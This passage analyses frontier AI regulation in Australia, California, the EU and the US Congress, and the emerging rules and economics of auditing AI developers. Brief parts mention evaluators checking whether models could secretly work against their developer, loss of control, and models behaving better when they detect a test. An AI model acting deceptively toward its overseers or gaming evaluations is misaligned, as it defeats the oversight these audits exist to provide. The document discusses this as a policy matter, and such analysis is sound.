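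A company that departed from the code could argue that it had complied with data protection law by other means. If it lost, the commissioner could fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The code can therefore strongly influence how an AI developer uses personal data, but it will have little bearing on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

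Australia plans broader standards. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
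- identify and manage serious risks from models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The last duty is the plan's clearest difference from SB 53, because a company would have to keep up with outside standards as well as its own framework.

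The government released the recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident on the same day. It accepted all 18, including one to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that AI agents cause. The review also recommended exploring limits on how authorities can use information that a company discloses. Without such limits, a company that reports early may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. But broad protection could let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting something that investigators were about to find.

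Australia has not published a draft law. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not given an amount, a start date or a definition of a frontier AI company. It also has not decided what counts as an incident or what time limit "rapidly" implies. The plan is a useful example of how to allocate responsibility, but it cannot be enforced yet.

### Weak promises and minimum standards

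The main objection to laws like SB 53 is that they penalise a company for breaking its framework but set almost no minimum for what the framework must promise. California lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not specify how long to test a model or how much risk is too much. One company can therefore promise four weeks of outside testing while another promises testing "where appropriate". As with voluntary commitments, the company that promises more is easier to catch in a breach.

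The size of this effect depends on the penalty. Suppose the company that promises four weeks of testing has a 20% chance of breaking its promise, while the vaguer company has a 1% chance. If each would pay the $1 million maximum for a breach, the expected penalties are

0.20 × $1 million = $200,000

0.01 × $1 million = $10,000

The stronger promise adds $190,000 in expected penalties, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The company will still make the promise if it brings in $5 million in business from cautious customers. But suppose the law treats each day of a breach as a separate violation, and a breach lasts 90 days. The maximum penalty is then $90 million, and the stronger promise adds $17.1 million in expected penalties, much more than it earns. Raising penalties without setting a minimum can therefore make companies promise less.

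Companies may already be separating their promises to the state from their promises to the public. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is lawful and may be sensible, since a company could reasonably want to experiment with safety policies that go beyond the law. But it means that a stronger promise in the voluntary document is not necessarily enforceable under SB 53.

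The objection is weaker against EU law. Signatories to the EU code also write their own safety frameworks and propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. The Commission could therefore act against a company that had followed an inadequate framework, while California's attorney general would need another law to do so.

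Defenders of the American approach think it is too early to set detailed minimums. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law leaves room for experiments while giving the state the information it needs. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that transparency would not be enough and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

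Another argument for modest laws is that they are more likely to pass. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals have generally failed while those close to existing industry practice have passed. The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some protection is better than none, but a law that mostly copies what companies already do will change little about how careful companies behave, and will mainly stop them from quietly dropping a practice.

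The argument about changing technology applies mainly to particular tests, and much less to duties such as keeping records or naming the person who approved a release. California would need another statute to add such duties or otherwise raise the standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the final version of the bill removed the attorney general's power to make rules and instead had the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature.

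### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would set federal minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to issue the requirements and would review them at least once a year. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which would close a gap in SB 53.

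The bill's duties increase with a company's size. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years. Each level in the table includes the duties of the level above it.

| Developer | Additional threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
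| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Pay for continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

The spending test would cover a company that invests heavily before it earns much, which a revenue test alone would miss. Breaching the transparency and reporting duties could cost a company up to $1 million a day. Such a penalty could discourage companies from making strong promises. The federal minimum would stop them from responding with an empty framework, but they could still avoid promising anything beyond it.

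A large frontier developer would also need to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it could lawfully develop or operate a frontier model. This requirement resembles registration more than licensing in American occupational law. The company would have to identify itself, its main owners and its contacts, but the filing rules would not let the government refuse a company because its model seemed unsafe.

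The bill has not become law. Sponsors from both parties introduced it on 23 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

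Much of the disagreement is about state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a different version that would preserve state laws that are more protective of the public than the federal law. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

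Companies would prefer one set of rules, and the trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure is poor evidence about frontier laws because most of it is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, and it covers all state AI laws, not just the three on frontier models. A federal minimum that states could exceed would leave some differences between state laws, but it would let a state fix a weakness without waiting for Congress.

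President Trump's administration has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Critics reply that the president has no power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but to enact a law they will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

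### Whether the United States already licenses models

In 2026 the federal government influenced which models companies could release, although no statute required them to get its approval. On one view, this amounted to licensing in practice. The government's testing centre, CAISI, had agreements to examine models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. After Anthropic restricted its powerful Mythos model in April, the White House considered a compulsory review, but according to CSIS, its June executive order made early government access voluntary.

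On 12 June, however, the government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That export restriction led Anthropic to disable the models and OpenAI to limit its next launch. Anthropic's competitors could reasonably conclude that they needed the government's consent to launch a powerful model, regardless of the executive order's terms.

Still, most releases needed no formal approval and the restrictions were temporary, so this was not a licensing system in the usual legal sense. A company that released a model without offering the government early access broke no general rule. The government's power came from export law and from the possibility that it might take further action.

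The informal system had some of the drawbacks of licensing without several of its safeguards. A licensing statute would normally set criteria for approval, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, and it would apply to every company that met the definition. Without published criteria, Anthropic could not know in advance what would satisfy the government, and the public could not tell whether officials had found a serious danger or simply wanted more control. The advantage of the informal system was that officials could act within days on a model whose abilities no legislator had anticipated. A statute could keep that advantage by allowing a short emergency suspension, as long as officials had to give reasons and a court could review them.

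## Professional standards for the auditors of AI companies

Somebody competent has to check whether frontier developers follow the rules, whoever writes them. A regulator could do this with its own staff, or the law could leave it to private auditors and impose professional duties on them. The developers would still belong to no professional body, but their auditors would have to follow a code and could lose the right to practise.

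### How financial audit reaches companies outside a profession

The law requires a listed company to obtain an opinion on its accounts from a qualified auditor. The auditor belongs to a profession, but the company does not, so no professional body can expel it for publishing false accounts. The auditor can approve the accounts, approve them with stated exceptions, call them misleading, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. Lenders and investors react badly to anything less than full approval, so the company has a reason to correct what the auditor finds.

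Auditors have reason to be careful because a bad audit can end a career or a firm. In 2002 an American jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Andersen gave up auditing listed companies and had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

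For this to work with AI, developers would have to obtain an auditor's opinion, and auditors would need access and agreed criteria. Somebody would also need the power to punish careless auditors, and somebody would have to act on unfavourable opinions. California has dealt mainly with the punishment of auditors.

### California's register of AI auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The one with more legal force, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires anyone to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its published framework under SB 53 would probably qualify.

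Registration requires little proof of ability, with no exam or minimum qualification. An auditor must describe its services and procedures, list any certifications and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The audit firm itself must make sure that each audit team has the necessary skills.

The rules on conduct are more demanding. A registered auditor must:

- refuse an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though an ordinary fee does not count
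- refuse to audit its own work
- keep off the audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject as the company's employee in the previous 12 months
- follow widely recognised industry standards, where appropriate ones exist
- keep its evidence for at least 10 years

The auditor's report must give the results, describe any gaps in evidence or access, and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor gives this report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

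Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. An auditor removed from the register could no longer lawfully do covered audits. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of the rules by following their profession's code and standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

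An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job with the client while the audit is under way.

### Independent verification organisations

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for auditors who can assess the risks of an AI system. The governor signed it on the same day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organisation". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and operate independently of the companies they assess. Auditors may charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the result of the assessment.

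The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which in American terms is a certification rather than a licence. The procedures must cover conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence.

California's SB 813 gives developers only a modest incentive to hire such an organisation and does not require it, whereas Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against lawsuits if a designated body had certified their model, and a later draft would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but is not conclusive. This weaker protection gives developers less reason to buy an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient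 auditor.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier AI, would be stricter. Verification organisations would need a federal licence and would have to show that they were independent of the whole AI industry, not just their clients. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. The organisation could keep its licence if it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. These rules would punish careless approval, but they could also encourage organisations to report every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

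### Britain's attempt to build a profession

Britain has started with the profession. In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, for an initial year. Its members include the national accreditation and standards bodies, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

In its first year, the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that assurance work requires, and a map of the information assurance providers need from the companies they assess. BCS says practitioners will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* leaves certification or registration until these foundations are in place. In September, *One year on*, by the technology trade association techUK, described the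 work as under way. The consortium is not known to have published a finished code by early December.

About 12,500 people worked in AI assurance in Britain, according to a 2024 estimate that BCS repeats. Many of them presumably check ordinary systems, such as recruitment tools or medical software, and a voluntary register could help customers choose an assessor. It would help less with overseeing frontier developers, who can refuse to admit a registered assessor.

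### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers have begun to let in evaluators they choose themselves. In September, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

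The arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looks more independent. In mid-October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees can share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

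Anthropic compared this to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about a full audit, although six people could investigate a particular incident well. A more basic difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

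OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms below come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes OpenAI and the evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
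| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The blogger welcomed these projects but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read internal Slack messages, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its compliance with the White House accord, which calls for an outside assessment of whether a company's controls work. Some of the projects examine parts of those controls, but together they do not amount to an audit.

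METR's access at Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI has agreed to short pilots. No findings from either programme are known as of early December.

### Few binding rules for AI auditors

Anthropic's four conditions for outside evaluators are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These would make reasonable principles for a profession, but the company that wrote them is about to be audited. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests, partly because many earlier evaluations treated models as simple chatbots.

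| Tier | What exists or is planned for AI auditors | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | California's duties of independence, objectivity and competence, from 2029; a voluntary British code, in preparation | A common code that binds auditors now |
| Mandatory standards | California's rules on conflicts, reports and records, from 2029; criteria for verification organisations, due by 2028 | How much testing is enough, what access an auditor needs, and when it must refuse to give an opinion |
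| Guidance | OpenAI's playbook; British work on access to information | Agreed methods from a body independent of the developers |

The gaps in the middle tier matter most. A panel could discipline an auditor for owning shares in a client, but it would struggle to decide whether two weeks of testing was negligent. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, arguing that objective standards for judging AI auditors did not exist. But the rules on conflicts and records do not depend on such standards, and California's agency can add professional standards later. The planned industry standards body could write some of the missing technical detail, though developers would then be setting the tests for their own auditors.

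### When the audited company pays

Audited companies usually pay their auditors, and an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. KPMG audited the construction company Carillion for 19 years, earned about £29 million from it, and never issued a qualified opinion. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. These cases show why regulators distrust the arrangement, though they don't prove that fees caused the failures.

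Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients, gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, and required audit firms to replace the lead partner on an audit after five years. It also created a public body to inspect audit firms. British and European rules normally require large listed companies to change the audit firm itself, not just the lead partner, at least every 20 years.

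The remedies have not made audits reliable. In 2023 the American inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. But few outsiders would have known about the problem without the inspections. California's register relies on reports of misconduct and does not provide for routine inspections.

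Changing who pays and chooses the auditor may work better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with nearly 500 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

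A similar fund for AI audits could collect a levy from developers and assign each one an auditor. It would also address the problem of auditors depending on a few clients for their fees. International ethics rules for accountants require safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. If a specialist audited only five frontier developers, at least one would provide 20% or more of its fees. A large consultancy could easily stay below the 15% threshold, but it is more likely to sell the developer other services, as Accenture's case shows. Non-profit evaluators can rely on donors instead of fees if they can raise enough to hire people whom AI companies also want.

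Independent funding would not give auditors access. British company law entitles a financial auditor to see the company's books and makes it a crime to knowingly mislead the auditor. Embedded evaluators have only the access their contracts allow, and employees may be afraid to help them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, other employees could reasonably hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous safety claims about loss of control.

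### What an auditor could honestly sign

An outside reviewer can already show that a company's argument about a risk is weak without measuring the risk itself. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI could automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. But no law required Anthropic to respond, whereas a similar opinion on a listed company's accounts would alarm its lenders.

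Like a licensed engineer, an auditor could certify what a company had tested, but not that the model is safe in general. Accountants' standards for this kind of work let them give an opinion only if they have suitable criteria to judge by, and there is no agreement on what "safe" requires or how to measure it.

Statistics also limit what testing can establish. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives approximately

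*p* = 3 / *n*

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A rate just under that limit could mean nearly a million failures in a billion runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the auditor would need about 30 million runs without a failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it detects a test.

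The FRONTIER Act would require verification organisations to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can check the evidence on each side, but a legislature or regulator would need to set a limit on the risk before an auditor could say whether a company had stayed within it.
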